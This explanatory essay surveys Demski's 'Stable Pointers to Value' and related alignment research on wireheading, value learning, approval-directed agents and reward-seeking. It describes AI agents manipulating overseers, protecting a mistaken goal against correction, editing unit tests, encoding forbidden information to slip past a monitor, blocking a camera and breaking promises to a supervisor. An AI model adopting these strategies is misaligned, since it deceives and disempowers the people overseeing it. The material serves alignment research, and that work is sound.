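# Abram Demski's "Stable Pointers to Value" and the problem of environmental goals

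## Wireheading, and why judging plans by the current goal solves only part of it

*Stable Pointers to Value* is a series of three short forum posts in which Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, asks how to make an artificial agent pursue a state of the world. He published the first in 2017 and the other two in 2018. All three posts deal with the problem that an agent only receives stand-ins for the state its designers care about, such as a reward, a camera image or a person's approval. A capable enough agent may find the stand-in easier to control than the state itself. Demski uses "stable pointer" to mean a way of referring an agent to what people value without giving it a reason to tamper with whatever the reference depends on. The posts are exploratory, and Demski later listed them among the "brainstorming" posts of *Alternate Alignment Ideas* (2019).

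In this literature, an agent is a system that chooses actions by predicting their consequences. Many agents learn from a reward signal, a number given as feedback on how well the agent is doing. A utility function is a rule that assigns a value to each possible outcome, or to each whole history of what the agent did and observed. Reward and utility can agree for a long time, but they diverge once the agent can reach the machinery that issues the reward. It can then wirehead, which means taking control of the feedback meant to measure success instead of succeeding. The word recalls experiments with brain electrodes. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) cites the best-known case, from 1954, in which rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure center kept pressing the button that stimulated it and forgot to eat and sleep.

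### The easy problem

Suppose the designers have a utility function they are happy with, and a computer can calculate it. They still have to connect it to the agent, and the obvious way to do so fails. Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading because a known design change, from Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011), solves it.

Put the utility function in a box that monitors events and pays out a reward. A standard reinforcement learner considers each available action *a*, predicts the histories *h* that might follow, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward:

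choose *a* to maximize Σₕ P(h | a) · (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ)

P(h | a) is the probability of history *h* given the action, and the *r*'s are the rewards that would arrive in the course of that history. Dewey's observation-utility agent makes the same predictions but scores them differently. It applies its present utility function *U* to each imagined history:

choose *a* to maximize Σₕ P(h | a) · U(h)

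Suppose a box gives a reward of 10 for a finished task, but anyone who opens it can rewire it to give 100 for doing nothing. The reward predictor expects 10 from the task and 100 from the rewiring, so it rewires the box. The observation-utility agent scores both futures with the box's current reward function. The future with the finished task scores 10. The future with the rewired box scores 0 because the task is left undone, and the 100 that the rewired box would output doesn't count.

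Nothing in the second rule forbids tampering. An agent that finishes the task and then rewires the box scores 10, exactly as if it had left the box alone; it just gains nothing by the rewiring. That spares the designers from having to foresee every form of tampering and attach a penalty to it. Demski makes much of this in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, where he describes people "trying patch after patch after patch" until a change of perspective makes the patches unnecessary. (Whether systems trained on reward come to predict and pursue reward in the first place is a separate dispute.)

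Demski compares the difference between the two agents to the distinction philosophers draw between using a word and mentioning it. "Paris is a city" uses the name, while "'Paris' has five letters" mentions it. The reward predictor maximizes "whatever the utility box puts out", and a rewired box fits that description as well as the original did. The observation-utility agent maximizes the function in the box.

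The argument so far ignores that a real agent acts many times, and its later actions will follow whatever function is in the box by then. Everitt and colleagues analyzed this case under the name "current-RF optimization" (RF for reward function), and they trace the design to a 2007 proposal by Jürgen Schmidhuber for programs that can rewrite their own code. A standard agent at time *k* maximizes the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over future times *t*, where Sₜ is the state of the world and Θₜ is the reward function in place at that time. A current-RF agent maximizes the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ), which scores every future state by the function in place now.

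In their example, an agent on a grid can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds and no rocks, but the starting reward function has this backwards. If the agent walks over the user's tile, the user corrects the function. Two other tiles let the agent switch the reward for rocks or for diamonds between −1 and +1. An optimal standard agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. A current-RF agent's behavior depends on whether it plans with the knowledge that a new reward function would change its later actions. If it does, it avoids the user's tile, keeps the mistaken function and gathers rocks. If it instead plans as though its present function will govern all its later actions, it has no reason to seek or avoid a correction. It crosses the user's tile while going about its task, the user corrects the function, and the agent gathers diamonds as intended.

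Judging plans by the current goal removes the motive to inflate the reward, but it can give a far-sighted agent a motive to protect a wrong goal. The better-behaved variety also depends on the assumptions that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions and that rewards depend only on the state of the world. A far-sighted agent can have motives toward its reward function other than preserving it, unless the function also carries no information about how the world will develop. Everitt and colleagues expect these conditions to fail in some settings. For instance, if other parties can read an agent's reward function, the agent might edit it to convince them that it is inclined to cooperate. Even where every assumption holds, somebody still has to supply a good reward function.

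### The hard problem

Nobody can write out a utility function for what people value, so an agent meant to serve those values has to learn them from people. Demski's hard problem of wireheading is that the agent can manipulate those people, rather than tamper with its own reward as in the easy problem.

Dewey had allowed for learning. His agent can hold a probability distribution over candidate utility functions and revise it as evidence comes in:

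choose *a* to maximize Σₕ P(h | a) · Σᵤ P(U | h) · U(h)

The inner sum weights each candidate *U* by its probability given the history *h*. *Value learners & wireheading* describes this as using the distribution "that would hold if that future came to pass". This creates a problem because the agent's actions help determine which future comes to pass, and some of those actions influence the person who supplies the evidence.

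Suppose the agent gives weight 0.9 to the human holding a demanding goal, on which it can score at most 2, and weight 0.1 to the human holding an easy goal, on which it can score at most 10. Work on one goal scores nothing on the other. If the agent asks which goal the human holds, gets an honest answer and acts on it, its expected score is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8. If it can instead talk the human into the easy goal, the human will sincerely endorse that goal, the evidence will put all the weight on it, and the agent will score 10 while following its rule correctly throughout.

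Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, describes a case in which the same pressure makes an agent avoid learning. The agent is split evenly between valuing cake and valuing death, and it can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It has worked out that if it asks which value is right, the answer will be cake. Asking is therefore worth 1, because it would then bake one cake. If it does not ask, it stays undecided, and three deaths at half weight are worth 1.5, so it kills three people without asking. Armstrong notes that if cake had been the easier option, the agent would have schemed to get the answer.

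His remedy, which he has developed in several versions, is called indifference. The designers arrange the agent's rewards so that it gains nothing by influencing a particular event, here the human's change of mind. In the example with two goals, the weights stay at 0.9 and 0.1 however persuasive the agent is. Persuading the human to change their mind and then serving the easy goal is now worth 0.1 × 10 = 1.

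| What the agent does | Score if persuasion shifts the weights | Score if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Asks honestly and serves the answer | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Serves the demanding goal without asking | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Persuades the human, then serves the easy goal | 10 | 1 |

Freezing the weights against evidence as well as persuasion would be a mistake, because the agent would then have no reason to ask for an honest answer. Nine times in ten it would hear "the demanding goal" and produce something its frozen weights value at 1.8, and one time in ten it would hear "the easy goal" and produce something they value at 1. That averages 1.72, a little less than the 1.8 it gets by never asking. Armstrong describes this mistake too, and says it is easy to make without noticing. He wants evidence to move the weights without the agent controlling the direction. His condition, "conservation of expected ethics",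 requires that whatever the agent does, the weight it expects a goal to have afterwards equals the weight the goal has now. Honest asking meets this condition, since the easy goal's weight goes to 1 with probability 0.1 and to 0 otherwise, which still averages 0.1. Persuasion violates it by raising that weight from 0.1 to 1.

Even this turned out to be too weak. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues describe a chess player who is assigned a side by coin flip and is normally rewarded if that side wins. Before the flip, the player can choose to swap the rewards, so that it is rewarded if its side loses. Each of the two reward functions still has a probability of one half, so the expectation is unchanged. The player swaps anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. They call a learning process "unriggable" if the agent cannot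 shift the expectation. The stronger property, "uninfluenceable", rules out the swap because it requires the right reward function to be a fact about the environment, which the agent's actions can reveal but not alter.

Suppose a child asks a parent for career advice and adopts whichever goal the parent names. Being a banker is worth 10 to the child and being a doctor is worth 1. If the parents are bound to agree, the child learns a fact by asking either one. If the mother would say banker and the father doctor, and the child knows this, the child picks the career by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues prove that when a learning process is riggable in this way, an agent can accept a sure loss on every goal it is considering in order to steer the process toward one of them.

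*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) suggests ways to build the safe version, using the example of a robot at a concert venue. The robot hands out wristbands at the door to people it takes for adults. Later it serves drinks at the bar and earns a reward for each drink that goes to someone with a wristband, so it gives everybody a wristband. One repair is to make the bar reward depend on whether the customer would have a wristband if the robot had checked every ID. Handing out extra wristbands doesn't change this counterfactual, so the robot goes back to serving only the people it judges to be old enough. The repair needs a harmless default policy, and it leaves humans with less control than they might like. Everitt and colleagues point out that such an agent may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the default policy.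 For cases where people need control in the actual world, Armstrong and O'Rourke tie the reward to events the agent cannot influence, such as random spot checks by a human on one customer in a hundred.

Uninfluenceable agents can still behave badly to get information. An agent trying to learn what its user wants has a reason to ask, and perhaps also to interrogate the user by force, an example that Everitt and colleagues give. Demski treats approval-directed agents, which take whatever action an overseer would now approve of most, as a separate approach to the hard problem.

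### An agent inside its own utility function

In the title example of Demski's first post, the hard problem returns in a setting that seemed to exclude it. An AI maximizes coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for what humanity would decide if people knew more, thought better and had longer to work things out together. The AI cannot simulate an ideal society in full, so it reasons about what such a society would conclude. It appears to be an observation-utility agent with a fixed function. The ideal society's verdict seems to be fixed, and the AI merely unsure of it, as one might be unsure of a distant digit of pi.

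Suppose the people in the ideal society realize they are in a thought experiment meant to settle questions about the real world. They simulate the real world to understand it better, and the simulation contains an exact copy of the AI. Suppose the copy can break out and take over their deliberations. The copy decides whatever the AI decides, so if the AI is disposed to seize control, its copy will do so and make the society's verdict something very easy to satisfy. That verdict is the AI's utility function.

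Decision theorists disagree about how to treat a link of this kind. Evidential decision theory rates an action by what it is evidence for, so the softened verdict counts in favor of seizing control. Causal decision theory rates an action only by what it brings about. Nothing the AI does in the real world affects an imaginary society, so a causal agent ignores the link and attends to the real world. An indifferent agent, which ignores any influence its choices have on its estimate of its own utility function, does the same. Demski thought this agreement also mattered for decision theory. In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, he had tried to construct a well-posed example that favors causal reasoning, using agents that do not know their own utility functions, and the ideal society looked like such an example.

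He also called this picture "a little too clean", and it has at least two problems. Persuading a living human is an ordinary causal act, so a causal agent with Dewey's learning rule and the numbers above still chooses the 10. Indifference helps here, but causal decision theory does not. In the imaginary case, if the simulation is good enough, neither the AI nor its copy can tell which of them it is. A causal agent that gives some probability to being the copy must then accept that its actions may steer the society after all.

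Demski and Scott Garrabrant returned to the subject in *Embedded Agency*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) of the problems an agent faces when it is part of the world it reasons about. They place stable pointers under "robust delegation", the problem of handing one's goals to a more capable successor, and give the example of a drug that makes people care only about taking it. An observation-utility agent that had correctly located value in humans could have a motive to give them the drug.

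### When nothing can rule manipulation out

Designers could sidestep the hard problem by having the agent serve the human exactly as that person is now, or was a moment ago. Persuasion can only change the person's later values, so the agent gains nothing from it. Demski considers this option in his 2021 post *The Pointers Problem*. The agent's goal then changes whenever the person's values do, and Demski suspects that this may be the best anyone can do, because nobody can be fully aligned with a person who is not aligned with themselves. Designers could instead have the agent serve the human as that person was when the agent was switched on. Its goal would be more stable, but it might manipulate the person's later self, or resist shutdown, on behalf of the earlier one.

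Both versions assume that the agent cannot affect the past. If it could travel in time, it would again have an incentive to manipulate the person whose values it serves, this time by going back to do it. Demski raises time travel mainly because it resembles the ideal society case, in that the agent can influence a source of values that had seemed safe from it. He therefore states a "very hard problem of wireheading", which is the hard problem plus the assumption that there is no way to rule out manipulation. One reader replied under the post that time travel need not matter if the agent takes the human's values from its model of the present and never recalculates them for the futures it imagines, but granted that it is unclear what such an agent's model should predict once time travel is possible.

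Demski doubts that the very hard problem has a perfect solution, though he admits to a strong feeling that there ought to be an elegant one. The best proposal he has seen, which he thinks originated with Armstrong, is to delete the manipulative causal paths from the agent's model before it makes a decision. He does not know how anyone would identify them. (A good explanation changes a person's mind too.)

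Even if someone could, he has two further objections. The first is that the AI's behavior would then depend heavily on its prior, the probabilities it starts out with. If people were so suggestible that they took on any values the AI proposed, an AI with the path of influence cut would serve a mixture of all the values it might have proposed, each weighted by its prior probability. In the example of the two goals, the weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would come entirely from the prior and would not reflect any fact about the human.

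The second objection is that an agent with paths missing from its model will predict things that cannot happen. In Demski's example, an AI must not manipulate its creator, Sally. Ben is in the same room, hears the same words, and is just as easy to sway. The AI has deleted its influence on Sally from its model but kept its influence on Ben, so it predicts that a remark will change Ben's mind but not Sally's. It may then choose a plan that works only if they react differently, when in fact they will react the same way.

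## Teaching an agent a goal about the world beyond its sensors

Even without manipulating anybody, an agent can miss its goal by controlling what its own sensors report. Demski discusses this problem in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, borrowing its name from *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 MIRI research agenda by Jessica Taylor, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch. One of the agenda's eight topics, "generalizable environmental goals", is how to build a system that reliably pursues goals defined by the state of its environment rather than by its sensory data. For example, "there is a bridge over the river" is an environmental goal, while "my camera shows a bridge over the river" is a goal about sensory data that an agent can reach without a bridge. The problem is narrower than learning human values, since an agent that reliably builds real bridges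 could still build them where nobody wants them.

Bill Hibbard proposed a general remedy in *Model-Based Utility Functions* (2012). His agent first infers a model of its environment and then computes utility from the state of that model, so an agent that knows it has hung a picture over its camera gains no utility from doing so. The designers don't know in advance what the learned model will look like, so Hibbard has them write specifications for the agent to match to structures in the model. *Half-baked idea*, an informal forum post, gives an example of how the matching can go wrong. An AI watches a room of animals through a camera and looks for things in the world that have the animals' sizes and move as they do, but the moving pixels on the camera's screen also fit that description.

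Demski considers agents that instead learn the goal from labelled examples. He describes three ways of doing this and compares them to the reward learners, observation-utility agents and approval-directed agents in his first post, though he calls the analogy "fairly messy".

### Learning from images

Suppose an agent has to learn bridge-building from recordings. People label each recording as a success or a failure, and a neural network learns to predict these labels from the images. The agent then looks for plans that lead to images the network scores highly. One easy plan is to play a video of bridge-building in front of its own camera. An observation-utility agent would also choose this plan, because its utility function is the network, and the network gives the video the top score.

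The designers can add a negative example to the training data in which somebody puts a television in front of the camera and plays footage of a bridge. The network learns to give televisions a low score, but it may still accept a projector or a painted backdrop. Demski objects that the designers would have to think of every such trick in advance, because the rest of the system may keep learning after the network has stopped. He compares this to punishing an agent for each separate way of tampering with its reward. Negative examples cannot help at all if a trick produces exactly the images that a real bridge would, because a network that receives only images must give the trick and the bridge the same score.

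### Learning from a model of the world

In Demski's next proposal, model-utility learning, the system first learns a model of the world from unlabelled observations, aiming only to predict well. It then uses the model to work out what physically happened in each labelled recording, and trains a classifier on those physical situations. When the agent considers playing a video to its camera, its model contains a screen and no bridge, so the classifier rejects the plan. The classifier should also reject tricks nobody has shown it, because none of them involves building a bridge.

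This approach still works when the system's model changes. A system might at first represent a bridge as a few solid blocks and later, after learning more physics, as a great many atoms. A goal stated in terms of blocks would then lose its meaning, a problem known as an ontological crisis. But since the designers still have the recordings, the system can describe them again in its new terms and retrain the classifier until it gets the old labels right.

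The classifier is supposed to learn "a bridge gets built", but the labelled data also fits the labelling hypothesis, on which the goal is whatever people recorded for this system and labelled as a positive example. The labelling is itself a physical event, so a good enough model of the world will include it.

| What people recorded | Label | "A bridge gets built" | "People recorded this for the system and labelled it positive" |
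|---|---|---|---|
| A crew builds a stone bridge | Positive | Yes | Yes |
| A crew digs a ditch | Negative | No | No |
| A screen shows a bridge to the camera | Negative | No | No |
| A crew builds a footbridge, and a tired labeller marks it as a failure | Negative | Yes | No |

The last column agrees with the label in every row, and would in any row the designers added. To rule out the labelling hypothesis, they would need an example where the column and the label differ, but as Demski writes, "You can't label an example as both positive and negative!"

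One reader asked whether this was just overfitting, as when a system that learned the piano in a green room concludes that playing the piano requires a green room. The two mistakes are similar, but the designers can correct the one about the room by also training the system in a blue room. They can't correct the other by collecting more varied examples, because every labelled example has been through the labelling process.

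With perfect labels the two hypotheses fit equally well, so the system's choice depends on its prior. A preference for simplicity may favor the intended goal, which doesn't mention cameras or labellers. Mistaken labels reduce that advantage. Suppose that 1 label in 100 is wrong and that the system selects the hypothesis with the shortest total description, including the bits needed to correct its errors. The intended goal then needs about 0.08 bits of correction per example, while the labelling hypothesis needs none. If the labelling hypothesis takes 1,000 more bits to state, it overtakes the intended goal after about 12,400 examples, and more data of the same quality widens its lead.

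An agent that adopted the labelling hypothesis would see no value in a bridge that nobody recorded, and it would count a heap of gravel as a success if it could get a person to label it as one. So it would have a reason to manipulate the labellers, which is the hard problem of wireheading again. Another reader, who had in mind anything that would cause a person to apply the label, feared that such a system would "create stimuli that would hack your brain". Demski's version is more literal and covers only the situations that people actually recorded and labelled for this system.

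### Asking about worlds without labellers

Demski tells the reader who feared brain-hacking stimuli that he shares the intuition that explaining the mistake to the system should be enough, but he thinks people have to change how they give feedback. In what he calls human hypothesis evaluation, the system still learns a world-model by prediction and a goal from labels, but people also judge the hypotheses it is considering, and it tries to anticipate their judgments. He is unsure of the details. In one version, people classify situations that the system makes up.

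A person asked about an imaginary planet with a bridge over a river but no people will say that it contains a bridge. The hypothesis "a bridge gets built" predicts this answer, but the labelling hypothesis predicts a no, because nobody on the planet recorded or labelled anything. If the person is asked instead about a world where labellers film a ditch and mark it positive, the labelling hypothesis predicts a yes, but the person will say no. Either of the person's answers is evidence against the labelling hypothesis of a kind that real recordings could never supply.

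To get these answers, the AI has to show a person the imaginary planet, which it represents as a state of a learned model. That state may be a long list of numbers in whatever terms were useful for prediction, so the AI has to translate it into words or pictures for the person to judge. If the translation is poor, or if the AI gains from a favorable answer, the person can be misled, like the camera watching a video. Demski calls the problem of explaining learned models to people "its own pandora's box". He also suspects that a utility function is the wrong thing to extract, and that the system should learn what a person would want it to do in each situation. That would require the AI to explain its own possible states of mind.

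The labelling hypothesis could also come back in a new form, "situations whose descriptions people approved". A classifier that receives only the state of the imaginary world can't easily express this, since the approval happened outside that world, but a system that also tracks where its questions come from could express it.

Demski's general point is that the way a system gets feedback matters a great deal. He likens this to section 4.1 of *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, a 2017 paper by Tom Everitt and others about agents whose reward readings are wrong in some states. A standard learner finds out what a state is worth only by visiting it and reading the reward there, so if a broken sensor reports a high reward, the learner has no evidence against it. Errors are easier to detect when the learner can also get information about a state from elsewhere. A person's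 verdict on the empty planet is similar, because it is evidence from outside the world being judged.

### Whether reward becomes the aim

In a comment under *The Pointers Problem*, Demski describes the problem with labels as one case of a very general failure, in which a system mistakes the process that produces its feedback for what the feedback was meant to teach. A classifier makes this mistake if it takes "bridge" to mean "labelled as a bridge", and a reinforcement learner makes it if it adopts reward as its goal.

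He was answering a critic who doubted that most learners would do this. The critic argued from shard theory, which says that a mind's values are many separate influences on its decisions, called shards, built up by past reinforcement. Alex Turner makes the same case in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022). On this view, reward strengthens whatever thinking led up to it during training. An agent rewarded for building bridges may come to care about bridges, and if it later discovers how to set its own reward, it will notice that doing so builds no bridges. AIXI, a theoretical agent that by definition takes the action it predicts will bring the most reward, would wirehead. The critic saw no reason to expect the same of agents that never come to care about reward.

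Demski grants that wireheading does not follow from the definition of reinforcement learning. In his 2021 post, he says a system could learn that its reward comes from achieving the task, but he expects this belief to predict the rewards slightly less well than an accurate model of the reward process. He also argues that feedback on a system's outputs cannot distinguish a system that has learned the intended concept from one that models the feedback. In the critic's terms, a shard that models the feedback process scores very well under that process, so training will not weaken it, but it may weaken other shards.

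This shows that training won't remove such a shard, but not that one will form or come to dominate. As long as the feedback is accurate, a shard that simply cares about bridges also earns full reward. But each time a labeller rewards a fake bridge, training strengthens the shard that models the labeller relative to the one that cares about bridges.

### An experiment on reward-seeking

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) apply the same argument as Demski to language models: a model that correctly anticipates its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, earns high reward, so training cannot penalize the strategy. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards, and they measure this by changing the belief and observing the behavior. The method resembles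 Demski's imaginary planet in that both use an invented world where two hypotheses that normally agree lead to different answers.

They generated thousands of documents, including memos, articles and transcripts, set in a world where OpenAI's grader prefers one style of Python code and another party prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy tends to write code in the style its documents attribute to the grader, the model is favoring the grader's preference over the other party's. They included the other party because a model that learned only the grader's preference might infer that users share it and adopt the style to please them.

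The team tested four checkpoints (copies of a model saved at successive stages of training) from a single training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later checkpoints favored the grader more strongly than the earlier ones, whether the grader was in conflict with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Results changed comparatively little for conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

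In a further test, the model must promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, then finds that keeping the promise means failing its coding task. The documents now described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty, or the reverse. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The figures for an early checkpoint were 40% and 24%. A test in which the model could falsify regulatory reports showed the same pattern.

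They also examined what happens when the feedback is faulty. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two models on coding tasks in a way that taught them to edit the unit tests instead of solving the problem. The average shift toward the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in the other, Kimi K2.5. This fits the expectation that rewarding the wrong thing favors a system that attends to the rewarder.

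These results weaken the critic's suggestion that the worry applies only to agents like AIXI. A language model trained on reward can learn to act on its beliefs about the grader, and in this run it did so more as training went on. The results don't refute the claim that reward need not become the aim. Højmark and colleagues studied a single run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the run left out safety training, so it can't show whether values instilled beforehand would have survived. Their definition also covers a model that pleases its grader only as a means to something else. And writing code in a grader's favorite style is very different from seizing control of the reward, though they think a reward-seeker might attempt that in the limit.

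Some theoretical work addresses when to expect reward-seeking. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a very simple simulated learner to show that a trait can spread without appearing in the reward function, so long as it tends to accompany actions that earn reward. Caring about bridges could spread this way as easily as caring about reward. *Physics of RL*, a forum post with a mathematical toy model, suggests what might favor reward-seeking. Working out what the grader rewards helps in many training environments, whereas a trick that works in one may be useless in the next. In the model, reward-seeking can therefore come to dominate even when it is rare at first, if training is varied enough and reward-seeking starts with some advantage in skill. The post describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including that getting better at a task directly does nothing for the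 reward-seeking route. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to measure the training pressures that make a trait more common, so that researchers can compare and test arguments like these.

### The order of training

The critic's case depends partly on timing, because an agent that comes to care about bridges before it understands its own reward may go on caring about them afterwards. Demski's argument applies whatever the timing, since a shard that models the feedback is safe from correction if it forms "at any point". As a precaution, though, he would teach a system that its task is to pick up human values before teaching it particular values, because a system that has understood the task can help correct later mistakes. The reply was that an ordinary wish for people to have resources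 and use them freely might be easier to instill than a value as unusual as doing right by humans while being unsure what "humans" refers to.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, offer some evidence that early values last. They trained small agents to find an object of a certain color and shape in a maze, then retrained most of them on a different object. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, including combinations it had not encountered before, and recorded which object it reached first. The agents still tended to favor features of their first goal, even features that were not part of the second. When the two goals shared a feature, such as the color red, the agents came to value that feature more and put much less value on whatever was new in the second goal. Reversing the order of the two stages could significantly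 change an agent's final preferences.

This supports the critic's claim about persistence, but only persistence against retraining on another object. The maze agents were small image-processing networks that received accurate rewards and could not tamper with them.

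## Human approval, and goals stated in a human's picture of the world

In Demski's proposal for learning a goal, people judge the hypotheses a system is considering. An approval-directed agent goes further and consults human judgement about every action. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed this design in 2014 and described it with an agent called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur doesn't plan ahead to get more approval later.

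In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski compares this to the design of observation-utility agents, with Hugh's present opinion in place of the present utility function. Hugh would approve of anything once brainwashed, but Arthur judges the plan to brainwash Hugh by his present opinion of it, which is very low.

Christiano also considers a milder kind of influence. Action X would make Hugh raise all his ratings by 0.2, while Hugh always rates action Y 0.1 higher than X. If he would normally give X 0.5 and Y 0.6, an agent that wants a high rating afterwards chooses X and gets 0.7. Arthur compares the ratings Hugh would give both actions in the same frame of mind, which are 0.5 and 0.6 before his ratings rise and 0.7 and 0.8 after, so Arthur chooses Y in both cases. For this to work, Hugh also has to rate actions that Arthur didn't take. The protection fails if Hugh would approve of being manipulated,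 or if somebody else could take over as overseer and approve of whatever put them there.

Christiano expects that even if such an agent had a somewhat wrong idea of what its user wants, it would still ask questions and avoid manipulation, so the user could correct it. In *Act based agents*, he argues that even a very vague understanding of people is enough to guess that they would not approve of being killed.

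### A learned stand-in for the human

Demski thinks it is hard to trust an approval-directed agent's learned model of the human, and hard for such an agent to compete with agents that plan ahead. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, explains why the agent needs a model of the human. A person considers several plans a second on an ordinary day, so an AI doing a useful amount of work might need billions or trillions of judgements. It would also frame its plans in terms of a world-model that people can't read. A learned model of the human therefore has to judge the plans, and its judgements may differ from the real person's.

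The second difficulty is that the stand-in knows only what the person knows. Byrnes imagines an AI that is inventing nanotechnology and deciding whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The overseer doesn't know what the phrase means, so a faithful model of the overseer can't evaluate the plan. Christiano accepts that such agents have only as much foresight as their users, and thinks this is partly why they are safe. He hopes users can keep up by getting help from other AI systems and taking days over decisions that an AI makes in seconds.

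Alex Turner objects, more basically, that an agent seeking the highest evaluation is looking for the evaluator's mistakes. If an evaluator wrongly gives top marks to one plan in a million, an agent that considers ten plans will probably miss it, but an agent that searches all million for the best score will choose it. Turner compares a child who cares about working hard with one who cares about doing whatever his mother would judge to be hard work. The second child benefits from any plan that would fool her.

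This objection applies even if nobody tampers with the evaluator. An agent that consults the present Hugh has no reason to change his mind, but it can still exploit his existing blind spots. Turner grants that approval-directed agents choose among actions, which are far fewer than plans, and that the problem should be mild when the actions are few and simple. But if an action can be three paragraphs of English, he expects a smart agent to find actions that exploit the evaluator.

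### Pride as a working example

Byrnes has always doubted that Christiano's methods for training such agents would work well, but he thinks the idea behind them may be sound because something like it occurs in people. In his example, Alex is proud of being honest and greatly admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval and might be able to get it by tricking Hugh into thinking that Alex is honest. The trick would impress the real Hugh later, but while Alex is deciding, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it, and this counts against the plan. The imagined Hugh therefore plays the same role as the learned stand-in and protects the real Hugh from manipulation.

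Byrnes attributes this to an innate drive that he calls "Approval Reward", which makes it pleasant for people to think that someone they admire would approve of them. If the drive works as he describes, a generally intelligent agent can judge plans by another person's present opinion. That judgement may not always prevail, since Alex may have stronger reasons to deceive Hugh.

It also leaves Demski's two difficulties open. Alex's idea of Hugh may be wrong, and one reader asked what would correct imagined approval if it drifted away from what is good. Byrnes replied that he has no plan for aligning AI and offers the example to make the problem less confusing. As for competence, he notes that a string theorist might try to live up to a cartoon character, who certainly can't evaluate string theory. The character can influence how honestly the physicist works but can't judge which theories are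 promising.

### Training on approval in place of results

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested a training method with a similar aim, called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an action according to all the rewards that follow it, so an agent can learn to take early steps that only bring reward later. MONA reinforces an action only according to the reward for that step, which includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be in future. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks worthwhile to the overseer.

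In the first MONA experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for tests that were correct, whether or not they covered the problem well, and for code that passed its own tests. After about 500 training steps, the model trained in the ordinary way wrote the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, then submitted code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model received the same rewards at each step but wrote code that sorted the list. It scored lower than the ordinary model on the training reward but higher on a separate set of good tests.

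In the second experiment, a model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. The researchers had deliberately biased the correct answers, which matched nationality every time and the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary model beat this without alerting a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality. It conveyed nationality through tone, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality made little difference to its performance.

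The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, took place on a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per step, for up to 50 steps. The researchers wanted it to push in one box, after which a camera would see the box and end the episode. The agent could earn more by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both into the hole.

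| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Pushed in one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Heath (2026) calculated these figures in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* from data the MONA team released for a version with a neural network. When Farquhar and colleagues let a simpler agent optimize over more steps at a time, it began to block the camera.

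The overseer in the grid world was unrealistically good because the researchers computed its approval from a policy that already did the task as intended. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about Demski's worry over a learned stand-in. Heath replaced this overseer with small classifiers that learned to predict intended and unintended behavior. The best resulting agent never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most configurations only once. An agent that usually fails at the task has little chance to cheat at it, so the lack of cheating isn't much evidence that a learned overseer is safe.

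MONA also requires that approval not depend on results. In one version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval of each summary on the decision a separate, fixed model made after reading it. The trained model soon learned to write summaries that led the fixed model to take nationality into account. An overseer who wants to approve only good plans would naturally like to see how they turn out, but basing approval on the outcome gives the agent a reason to cheat again.

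Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or later rewards, but it does have an incentive to control its present approval, for instance by making a rater believe that an action will turn out well. This is a danger within a single step, much like the one Turner describes, and the method doesn't address it. They also accept some loss of performance. In a 2016 game, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that baffled top players and later proved brilliant. An overseer who can't see the point of such a move won't approve of it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for present systems. They developed it for much more capable ones whose cheating people might be unable to detect.

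### Values that depend on a model of the world

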